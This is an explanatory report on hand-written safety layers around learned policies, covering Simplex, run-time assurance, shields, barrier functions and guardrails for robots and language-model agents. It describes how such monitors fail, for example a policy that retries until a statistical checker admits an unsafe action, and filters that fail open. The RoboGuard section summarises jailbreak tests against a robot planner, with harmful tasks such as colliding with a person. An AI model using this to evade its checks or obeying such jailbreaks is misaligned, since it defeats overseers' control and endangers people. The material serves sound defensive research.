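# Hand-written safety rules around learned AI systems

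## How a rule layer around a learned policy is built

Many AI systems now in use combine a learned policy with a rule layer. The learned policy is a trained model that maps what the system observes to what it does or says. The rule layer is a set of explicit conditions that people write and keep outside the model, and that can block, change or replace what the policy proposes. Engineers use this design in driverless cars, robots, content moderation, chatbots and software agents, mainly because people can read and test the rules, while nobody can work out from a large neural network's weights how it will behave in every situation.

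Serve Robotics' sidewalk delivery robots, which operate in several American cities, are a simple case. Their onboard software combines end-to-end learning with what the company's head of safety, Jake Streeter, calls a "physics-grounded, rule-based guardrail system" in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026). Open-source software is a better source for rules with numbers in them. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents a filter on a robot's speed commands that works the same way whether a conventional planner or a learned policy issued them.

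Three rules from Nav2's example settings show how a rule layer can limit a learned policy's speed. Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second and a pedestrian stands 2 metres ahead. If we treat the robot as a point to simplify the arithmetic, it would reach her in 1.3 seconds. The first rule requires at least 2 seconds, so the layer reduces the speed to 1 metre per second. She steps aside, and as the robot passes she is 0.4 metres to its left. The first rule no longer applies because she is out of the robot's path, but she is inside a zone, extending half a metre to each side of the robot, where a second rule limits speed to 0.4 metres per second. A third rule stops the robot if anything comes within 0.3 metres. When several rules apply at once, the layer follows the most restrictive one, so the robot would stop if she took one more step towards it.

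This example contains all the parts of a rule layer. The observation is the laser scan and the robot's current speed. The proposal is the policy's 1.5 metres per second. A predicate is a yes-or-no test, here whether at least four laser points fall inside the zone. The verdict follows from the answer and can be pass, cap at 0.4 metres per second, or stop. An intervention is any change the layer makes to the policy's proposal. If the policy had proposed 0.3 metres per second, which is under the cap, with the pedestrian close by, the predicate would still have been true, but the layer would not have intervened.

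The Nav2 filter's predicate counts laser points, so it can't distinguish a child from a lamp post. The robot stops if no fresh sensor data arrive within a set time (2 seconds by default). Engineers call this fail-closed, meaning the system does not act when the information it needs to judge an action is missing or faulty. Users can turn this behaviour off by setting the time to zero.

### Where the layer sits and what it can do

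Engineers can attach rules at four points, including the policy's input and output. Input rules screen what reaches the policy. In NeMo Guardrails, a library for applications built on language models, "input rails" can reject a user's message or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Output rules screen what the policy produces. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* says the library's output rails filter, edit or block a response before the user gets it.

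Rules can also apply to the action, as the robot's speed cap does. For a language-model agent, they can check a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, read data or change something. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a user can attach a short script that runs before a shell command does. The example in the documentation denies any command that contains "rm -rf", the Unix instruction to delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. This is a small denylist, which refuses what is listed and permits everything else, whereas an allowlist permits only what is listed. A rule applied at this point can test the actual command, while a rule applied to the input has to rely on a prediction of how the model will respond.

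Last, the rules can sit at a switch that leaves the policy in control until the system comes near danger, then hands over to a backup controller, a simple controller that engineers already trust. The best-known case involves no AI. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS (automatic ground collision avoidance system) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce the field. The unreliable component was the pilot, but the architecture is the same as for a learned policy.

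Hobbs and colleagues also give the general form of the layer, a function that takes the state of the system, *x*, and the desired input, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the actual input, *u*<sub>act</sub>. Its first priority is to keep the state within its constraints, and its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as the constraints allow. The kinds of intervention differ in how much they do to meet the second priority.

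Blocking means the command does not run. Replacing runs the backup controller's command instead. Moving to the nearest allowed action means finding the permitted input closest to the proposed one. This is trivial for a speed cap (the smaller of 1.5 and 0.4), but for an aircraft with several controls it is an optimisation problem that the computer must solve many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a plain switch can flip back and forth near the boundary, wearing out actuators and jolting passengers. Engineers can reduce this by latching the switch, so that the backup keeps control until some release condition holds. The nearest-action method avoids the flipping but needs derivatives and more computing power.

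A layer can also refer a decision to a person. When a Serve robot detects that it is in what Streeter calls a "safety-constrained state", it flags the condition and a remote supervisor tells it what to do. A layer can also return an explanation, which a language model, unlike a motor controller, can use to try again. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise on running industrial plants, the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator reports the first test the proposal failed. Claude Code offers most of these options at a single point. A copy of its reference pages at jaan-to lists the verdicts allow, deny and ask, with one field for a reason and another for a rewritten command.

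### Why a small checker can guard a large model

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the engineering trade-off with two sorting programs, a very fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that somebody has proved correct. A programmer can use the fast one safely if she lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, gives it a time limit, and checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, she uses bubble sort instead. The combination always sorts correctly however the fast program works, and Sha notes that even a person could take that program's place.

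A rule layer relies on checking an output being easier than producing it, just as checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. In physical control, however, often no test can establish that a steering command is *correct*. Sha therefore requires the checker to establish only that the system would still be in a recoverable state after the command. If it would, the checker accepts the command without proof that it is correct.

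In return, engineers get a safety argument that does not depend on the model. Hobbs and colleagues observe that proving the checker safe gets no harder as the policy grows, and engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the policy changes, which may be the larger benefit if they retrain it every few weeks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a theorem prover to check such an argument, treating the untrusted controller as a black box. The proof has three obligations: the system must start safe; every monitored run of the untrusted controller must stay safe and, if the monitor's condition fails, must leave the system in a state that the backup can handle; and the backup must keep the system safe from there.

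The checker can ignore how the controller works, but somebody still has to bound what the controller can do between one check and the next. In the NASA example of one drone following another, the proof assumes that both drones' speeds stay between known limits, *V*<sub>min</sub> and *V*<sub>max</sub>. It works only if the monitor takes a reading at least every (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)/*A* seconds, where *A* is the braking rate. The team found this timing requirement while doing the proof.

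*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out other conditions for the safety guarantee to depend on the checker and not on the model, and these are easy to break. The policy must be unable to reach the actuators without going through the checker. Testing proposals one at a time is also not enough if the policy can retry, even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a statistical test wrongly admits an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If the policy can submit ten different unsafe proposals and carry out the first one admitted, the chance of an unsafe action is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. With fifty tries it is 92%. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent of one another.

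The remedy is to first compute the full set of allowed actions from the state and bound the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The bound then holds no matter how many actions the policy tries. The robot's speed cap already works this way, since it allows any speed from 0 to 0.4 metres per second, however many times the policy proposes one. Wan and colleagues also show that when the check is deterministic, all the statistical risk comes from estimating the state, which here means the pedestrian's position.

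A rule layer that is simple enough to verify has not necessarily been verified. According to Nav2's developers, its filter has no hard real-time safety certification because it runs on an ordinary processor with whatever sensors the user has. Like that filter, many rule layers are short and readable, but nobody has proved anything about them.

### From Simplex to run-time assurance

The design comes from work on factory and radar systems, and it responded to a worry about upgrading their software. In the 1990s, a plant manager with a working control system had good reason to refuse any improvement to it, since one bug could halt production. The usual protection was to have several computers vote on each output, but this did not solve the problem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, called this the upgrade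 paradox. If a minority of the computers are upgraded, the old majority outvotes them, but if a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new software takes the system down.

The Simplex architecture let new software run the plant while a trusted safety controller was ready to take over. Its developers demonstrated it at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited audience members to put bugs into the control program while it ran. By their account, control performance could improve but not get worse. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by Sha that Crenshaw (2008) summarises, later gave the approach its slogan. The Boeing 777 already used a similar arrangement. Its normal controller was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747. According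 to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller could stabilise while the normal controller was flying it.

Aviation standardized the idea under the name run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) covered drones with "complex functions". The revision, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers the method as an alternative to assurance at design time. It allows a manufacturer to use a component whose source code is unavailable, and to upgrade the component after certification with little rework. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already applied the term "complex function" to learned components. Such a component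 may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is meant to keep this from affecting safety.

By then researchers had also used neural networks as the untrusted component. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces this use to the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, in which a decision module switches from a neural controller to a verified one. Researchers have since extended the approach to language models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that use such models, and *GURU* (2026) puts a rules engine between learned agents and validated engineering tools.

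The Simplex guarantee depends on a verified backup controller. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the literature assumes one is available. The backup is often braking for a robot and usually a refusal for a chatbot or software agent. Refusing is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

### Written, compiled and learned checkers

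People use "guardrail" to mean three different things. The "rm -rf" script is a hand-written checker in the plainest sense, because a person wrote the condition and the computer evaluates it as written.

To build a compiled checker, a person writes a condition in a formal language, and software translates it into the program that does the checking. Maderbacher and colleagues write their requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. One of their examples requires a variable *x* to stay between −3 and 8 at all times. Others have the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within *t* seconds". A translator turns each formula into a small monitoring machine with a clock and a "bad" state, which it reaches if the system breaks the rule. This report counts compiled checkers as hand-written because people choose the condition. Mistakes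 can also enter through the translation or through any model of the physical system that the software relies on.

A learned classifier that reads a written policy is not a hand-written rule layer, even if the policy looks like a rulebook. The two are easy to confuse in Claude Code, where the place that holds the "rm -rf" script can also hold a prompt. The software then sends the prompt and the proposed action to a Claude model, by default a small and fast one, which returns yes or no (Armadillo has a copy of the relevant documentation). A person wrote the prompt, but the verdict comes from the model's training. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for vetting changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, correctly separates the two. Its gate enforces the admission procedure, while the judgement about what a change means stays probabilistic.

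A rough test for a hand-written rule is whether someone could work out its result from the inputs with pencil and paper. Many deployed layers mix hand-written rules with learned components. For example, "Slow down within one metre of a person" passes the test only after another component, usually a learned detector, has established that a person is there.

### Catch rate, false interventions and lost task success

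Three measures cover most of what one wants to know about a rule layer. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 speed proposals by a delivery robot's policy.

| | Layer intervened | Layer let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal would have done harm | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Proposal would have done no harm | 180 | 9,770 | 9,950 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the layer stops, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. A false intervention is one against a proposal that would have done no harm. There are 180 of these, which is 1.8% of the harmless proposals but 80% of the 225 interventions, so most of the robot's slowdowns were unnecessary. Because harmful proposals are rare, even a good checker can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Anyone quoting a "false positive rate" should say which of the two percentages it is.

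How much a needless intervention matters depends on the people it affects. The engineers behind Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough to make them do so. To determine when a recovery would count as a nuisance, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors are the opposite case, because reopening for nobody does little harm compared with closing on somebody.

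Lost task success is the drop in the share of tasks completed when the layer is on. If the robot completes 190 of 200 simulated deliveries with the layer off and 182 with it on, the loss is 4 percentage points. This loss cannot be calculated from the table, because most of the 180 false interventions only delay the robot by a few seconds. For a software agent, by contrast, one wrongly refused command may end the whole job. All three figures depend on the policy and the setting.

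## Working out which actions are safe: shields, barrier functions and backup controllers

A rule layer for a moving machine has to keep it out of bad states and also out of states from which it can no longer avoid a bad one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule right now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep within the rules indefinitely.

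A vehicle heading straight at a wall is in the safe set if it can stop before hitting the wall. Stopping from speed *v* with a braking rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the highest safe speed at distance *d* is √(2*ad*). A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can therefore travel at most 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall. The safe set depends on the machine as well as on the rule. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot can no longer stop in time from that distance and speed.

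Most machines have many more state variables than distance and speed, so designers have to compute the safe set or find a way to avoid computing it. They build a shield by computing the set in advance on a simplified, finite model. A barrier function describes the set's edge with a formula. A backup controller removes the need to describe the whole set, because the checker only has to establish that one known recovery would still work from the next state.

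### Shields

Software computes a shield from a specification of what must never happen and a model of how the world can respond to each action, both written by people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a hot-water tank as an example. The specification is in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next". It requires the water level to stay above 0 litres and below 100, and the valve to keep its new setting for at least three seconds whenever it opens or closes. The model gives only limits on the flow, with between 0 and 1 litre leaving the tank each second and between 1 and 2 litres entering each second while the valve is open.

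To make the shield cover the worst case, the software then treats control as a game against the environment. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any response that the model permits, and the controller loses if their moves ever break the specification.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to solve such a game backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of states that violate the specification. It then adds every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a response that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits an action only if every possible response to it leads to a safe state.

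Safe actions are easy to work out by hand for a cart on a track with four free cells and a wall in the fifth. Each turn, the controller commands "go" or "brake". "Go" moves the cart one cell. A moving cart that brakes slides one more cell before it stops, and a stopped cart that brakes stays where it is.

We begin with the wall and look for states that lead there whatever the command. The only one is cell 4 while moving, because "go" drives the cart into the wall and "brake" slides it there. We add that state to the set and look again. From cell 3 while moving, the cart can brake and stop in cell 4, where it can stay. There are no more states to add, so the computation is finished.

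| State of the cart | "Go" leads to | "Brake" leads to | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, moving | Cell 3, moving | Cell 3, stopped | Either |
| Cell 3, moving | Cell 4, moving | Cell 4, stopped | Brake |
| Cell 3, stopped | Cell 4, moving | Cell 3, stopped | Brake |
| Cell 4, stopped | Wall | Cell 4, stopped | Brake |
| Cell 4, moving | Wall | Wall | The cart never gets here |

The rule "never enter cell 5" alone would have allowed "go" from cell 3, since cell 4 is free, but on the next turn neither command would have prevented entry into cell 5.

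Now suppose oil on the track makes a braking cart slide either one cell or two, and the environment chooses which. Cell 3 while moving joins the dangerous set, because "go" leads to cell 4 while moving and "brake" may lead to the wall. Cell 2 while moving stays out, because braking there leaves the cart stopped in cell 3 or 4. The cart must therefore start braking one cell earlier every time, even if it slides two cells only once in a thousand stops.

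The water tank example becomes a game with 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues' software produced the shield in less than a second. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The software derived this limit from the three-second requirement, under which an open valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again.

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the number of states can be very large. A cart on a 100-by-100 grid with ten speeds and eight headings has 800,000 states, and adding a second such cart raises the number to 640 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle billions of states. Engineers can handle larger systems by leaving out whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or a delivery drone's destination.

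#### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing unsafe choices is easier to add to an existing system because the policy doesn't have to change, whereas providing a list works only if the policy can take it as an extra input.

A shield that corrects actions can ignore what the policy has learned about second-best options. Suppose a drone's policy proposes flying north, which is unsafe. East would be nearly as good, but the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance, which might be south. They fix this by having the policy rank its actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. If the ranking covers every action, the result is the same as offering the policy a list of safe actions. The choice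 between the designs matters more when the shield is also on during training, because it affects what the policy learns.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice would rule out. But a coarse model is consistent with many worlds, some of them very unlikely, so a minimally interfering shield can still block many actions that would have been safe.

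#### When no action is safe in the worst case

Sometimes the game has no solution. If other aircraft may fly in any direction at any moment, a drone can rule out a collision only by staying on the ground. Engineers can then use probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. They block an action only if, even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the risk of a violation within a set number of steps would exceed a threshold.

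The total risk can exceed the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step task in which each step offers a safe action and a risky one that fails 10% of the time, and the specification allows a 10% risk overall. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the policy could choose only safe actions afterwards. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a policy can take the risk four times and fail in 34% of runs (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>). Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because the stricter alternative is hard to compute and restricts a policy for past risks that did not lead to failure. A claim of "at most 10% risk" for a shield of this kind may therefore apply to each decision rather than to the whole mission.

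The threshold controls how cautious the route is. In a simulated delivery with a 5% chance of wind displacing the drone at each step, a shield with a zero threshold made the drone fly round a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, the drone could take a shorter path between the buildings.

Even a shield without probabilities guarantees safety only within its model. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction makes this unusually explicit. If the world does something the model excludes, such as a tank leaking 3 litres a second, the game counts as won and the proof no longer guarantees safety. The shield covers a disturbance only if somebody included it among the environment's moves. Computing time is less of a concern once the shield is built, because the machine only has to look up its current state. But it must identify that state correctly, which usually depends on sensors and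 a learned detector.

### Barrier functions

A robot arm's position and speed vary continuously, and cutting them into cells fine enough to be useful can produce an enormous game. A barrier function avoids the cells. It is a formula, *h*, that gives a positive number inside the safe set, zero at its edge and a negative number outside. The rule layer then enforces one condition on how *h* changes over time:

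d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*

Far from the edge, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly. The allowed rate shrinks to zero as *h* does, so *h* may not fall at the edge. The constant *α* sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge.

For a robot driving towards a wall, *h* can be its distance from the wall, *d*. If the robot approaches at speed *v*, then *h* falls at rate *v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α* · *d*. With *α* = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may go at up to 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second, the layer cuts it to 2. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 metre per second. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always drives at the limit is 74 centimetres from the wall after one second and 10 centimetres after three, and it never reaches the wall.

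When a robot can move in several directions, many permitted commands are available, and the layer looks for the one nearest to the proposal:

minimise ‖*u*<sub>act</sub> − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*

As before, *u*<sub>des</sub> is the proposed command and *u*<sub>act</sub> the actual one. This problem is called a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the command. Computers solve small quadratic programs very fast. Suppose the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it. The constraint limits only the motion towards the wall, so the nearest permitted command is 2 towards it and still 1 along it, and the robot slides past. A second obstacle would add a second constraint.

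A larger *α* delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. With *α* = 10, the same robot could keep going at 3 metres per second until it was 30 centimetres from the wall.

#### Where the simple version fails

The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Many machines instead take commands for force or acceleration, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that distance alone no longer works as a barrier function for them. Braking does not instantly change how fast the distance is shrinking, so the condition no longer depends on the command and the program has nothing to adjust. Applying the speed rule anyway can be dangerous. At 4 metres from the wall, the rule permits a speed of 4 metres per second, but a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from that speed.

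The fix is to include the braking distance in the formula. The function *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² is non-negative exactly when an approaching robot can still stop, and its rate of change does depend on acceleration. Nobody has such a simple formula for an arm with seven joints or an aircraft near a stall. Hobbs and colleagues say the method's key challenge is finding a large set of safe states that the controls can keep the system within.

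Disturbances matter even in the simple case. Suppose a conveyor belt carries our robot towards the wall at 0.2 metres per second and the rule layer doesn't account for it. The robot limits its own speed correctly at every moment and still hits the wall after 2.4 seconds. An engineer who knows the belt's maximum speed can subtract it from the robot's speed limit. The limit is then 1.8 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall, and the robot has to back away once it is within 20 centimetres.

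The proof also assumes continuous time, while a computer issues commands at intervals. If *α* = 10 and the robot holds each command for a tenth of a second, a robot driving at the limit reaches the wall in one step. The engineer therefore has to choose *α* and the update rate together. Finally, two obstacles closing in from opposite sides can leave no command that satisfies both constraints within the motors' limits, and the designer must decide separately what the robot does in that case.

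### Backup controllers

In the Simplex architecture, the decision module switches to the backup controller if the proposed command could, within one step, take the system to a state from which the backup cannot guarantee safety. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would follow and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain. Predicting the path in flight means engineers do not have to compute the safe set beforehand, but the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

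*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes when a backup controller takes over from a neural controller in a simulated rover. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can stop within 20 centimetres. The paper adds a safety margin of 20 centimetres, and 1 centimetre for obstacles that protrude between the beams of the rover's distance sensors. At each step the decision module simulates the neural controller's command for a tenth of a second. If the rover would then be at full speed with an obstacle nearer than 41 centimetres, the sum of these distances, the backup takes over and brakes.

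Early Simplex systems left the backup in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues return control automatically, but only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The extra 40 centimetres, which the rover covers in five steps at full speed, keeps control from switching back and forth. Another test they describe simulates the neural controller for a number of steps and returns control if it would not trigger a switch in that time.

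Interventions were rare but long. In 10,000 simulated runs through a field of twelve obstacles, the backup took over in 456, and in those runs it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds. Phan and colleagues were also retraining the neural controller while the backup drove, so these figures do not describe a fixed policy.

Their second case, an artificial pancreas that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, is harder because no controller can remove insulin from the body. The backup can only switch off the pump. A state therefore counts as recoverable only if blood glucose would stay above the danger level if the pump were switched off now and stayed off, so the layer has to intervene well before the glucose reading looks alarming. The team deliberately under-trained the neural controller, and by itself it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs.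 The architecture's guarantee applies to the simulated patient. If a real patient's glucose fell faster than the model predicts, the backup could switch off the pump too late.

#### Checking the backup while the system runs

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup controller. At each step, the policy proposes a single command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that starts with that command and is then meant to bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan stays safe and ends in a condition that the system can hold indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check does not finish in time, the module discards the plan and carries out the next command of the last plan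 that passed.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a checked plan, and the module replaces it only with another checked plan, so the system always has one to follow. The backup can be a neural network, and the system stays safe even when the backup is wrong. A bad backup lowers performance because the policy loses control more often.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The backup consisted of neural networks that compress the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other without Black-Box Simplex, but all stayed at least 1,602 feet apart with it. With fifteen, the unprotected system produced a collision, while the protected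 one kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Checking against the actual requirement can also interfere much less than a cautious controller does. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the unprotected system forced detours that kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600.

Separations this close to the limit are also safe only if the model is accurate. Half a foot of margin is enough in a simulation where the checker and the simulated aircraft use the same equations, but it would be meaningless in real flight. The remedy is to assume a bound on the errors, compute every state the system could reach within that bound, and require all of those states to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots on a laptop, and each check took about 2 milliseconds.

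Computing time is more limited for the aircraft. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. One processor handling fifteen aircraft could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each before the next decision was due. If time ran out, the guarantee would still hold because the aircraft would follow the stored plan, but the policy would then have little influence on where they went.

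In a system with several backup controllers, a recovery that is correct by itself can still break another rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A decision module that deals with the most critical danger first may make the aircraft pull up and cross the boundary.

### Robots steered by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and outputs movements for a robot arm. Such models often complete a task but knock over an unrelated object in the process. Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier functions around them.

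*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety layer that works without retraining the model it guards. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and a learned detector finds it in the image. A depth camera supplies points on the object's surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function measures the separation between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program finds the command closest to the model's own that keeps them apart. The layer is partly learned, because neural networks decide which object the hand-written condition applies to.

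Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π<sub>0.5</sub>, a widely used vision-language-action model, in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. With the arm free to move and rotate, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose too, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because obstacles the arm knocked over had often got in the way of the task. The layer's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

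Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran the published AEGIS code on the same benchmark with a different model naming the hazards. Collisions fell from 83.4% of episodes to 30.8%, almost exactly the drop that Hu and colleagues reported.

Collisions still occurred in nearly a third of episodes, despite the AEGIS paper's theorem that the gripper will not touch the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the layer has identified the right object and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on perception, and also on the rest of the arm, which the barrier does not cover.

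Agarwal's own filter covers more of the arm, with five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, and it tracks moving hazards. With the same perception and a stationary hazard, guarding the extra parts reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. Across six conditions, five of them with moving hazards, the full system reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The benchmark uses a strict definition of collision, which includes any disturbance of the object by more than a millimetre. The full system reduced the share of episodes in which the robot touched the hazard from 53.9% to 13.2%.

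Perception errors do not explain all the remaining collisions. When Agarwal gave the filter the simulator's exact shapes and positions, collisions still occurred in 14.4% of episodes. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how the forearm will move when the gripper does. A more basic problem is that the software carries out the policy's original command if the quadratic program has no solution, so it fails open exactly when the filter has found no safe command. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the reduction in collisions as a measurement, without claiming a guarantee for the deployed system.

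The filter also changes how the robot fails. On the stationary benchmark, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem with AEGIS. They suggest that the layer pushes the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the model then behaves erratically. In Agarwal's moving-hazard tests, overall task success hardly changed (62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it).

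Evidence from physical robots is limited. On a small tabletop arm, Agarwal recorded contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The direction of the effect matches the simulations, but 16 episodes with each setup are too few to establish its size.

Newer designs put the constraint closer to the model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the model's own attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of an image influence its output, to locate what the arm should avoid. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier constraint while the model is still generating its action. This may produce smoother motion than correcting the action afterward, but it makes the checker less separate from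 the model, so it is harder for engineers to replace the model without reworking the checker.

### Robots that follow a language model's plan

In other robots, a language model acts as a planner that issues commands such as "go to region 2", and conventional software does the driving. Whether an action is dangerous then often depends on its purpose. For example, driving to a doorway is harmless unless the robot has instructions to block an emergency exit.

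Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard for such planners. The designer writes general rules. In the paper's tests, these were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never sees the user's messages, reads the rules and the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas for that place, such as one forbidding the robot to go to region 2. Conventional software turns the formulas into a small state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out; otherwise the robot gets a plan that satisfies the formulas.

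RoboGuard and AEGIS are both partly learned, but in different ways. In RoboGuard, people write the principles, a model writes the conditions that the robot has to meet, and only the enforcement is deterministic. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies those conditions, but not that the conditions are the right ones.

The main test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It covered seven harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person or finding a place for a bomb, with ten versions of each, in three simulated environments. With the strongest jailbreak, the unprotected robot's planner complied in 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, a catch rate of about 97.5%. When the attacker could also read RoboGuard's internal state and adapt, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. In a test of 35 harmful prompts on a physical wheeled robot,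 the jailbreak succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to show much about how often it would intervene wrongly in ordinary use.

The failures came from formulas that the second model got wrong or left out. Some scenarios, for instance, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate test, 4.3% of attacks got through. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning before it wrote the formulas raised that figure to 12.8%, and making its output more random raised it to 25.7%. Both the planner and RoboGuard used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so the rates could now be higher or lower.

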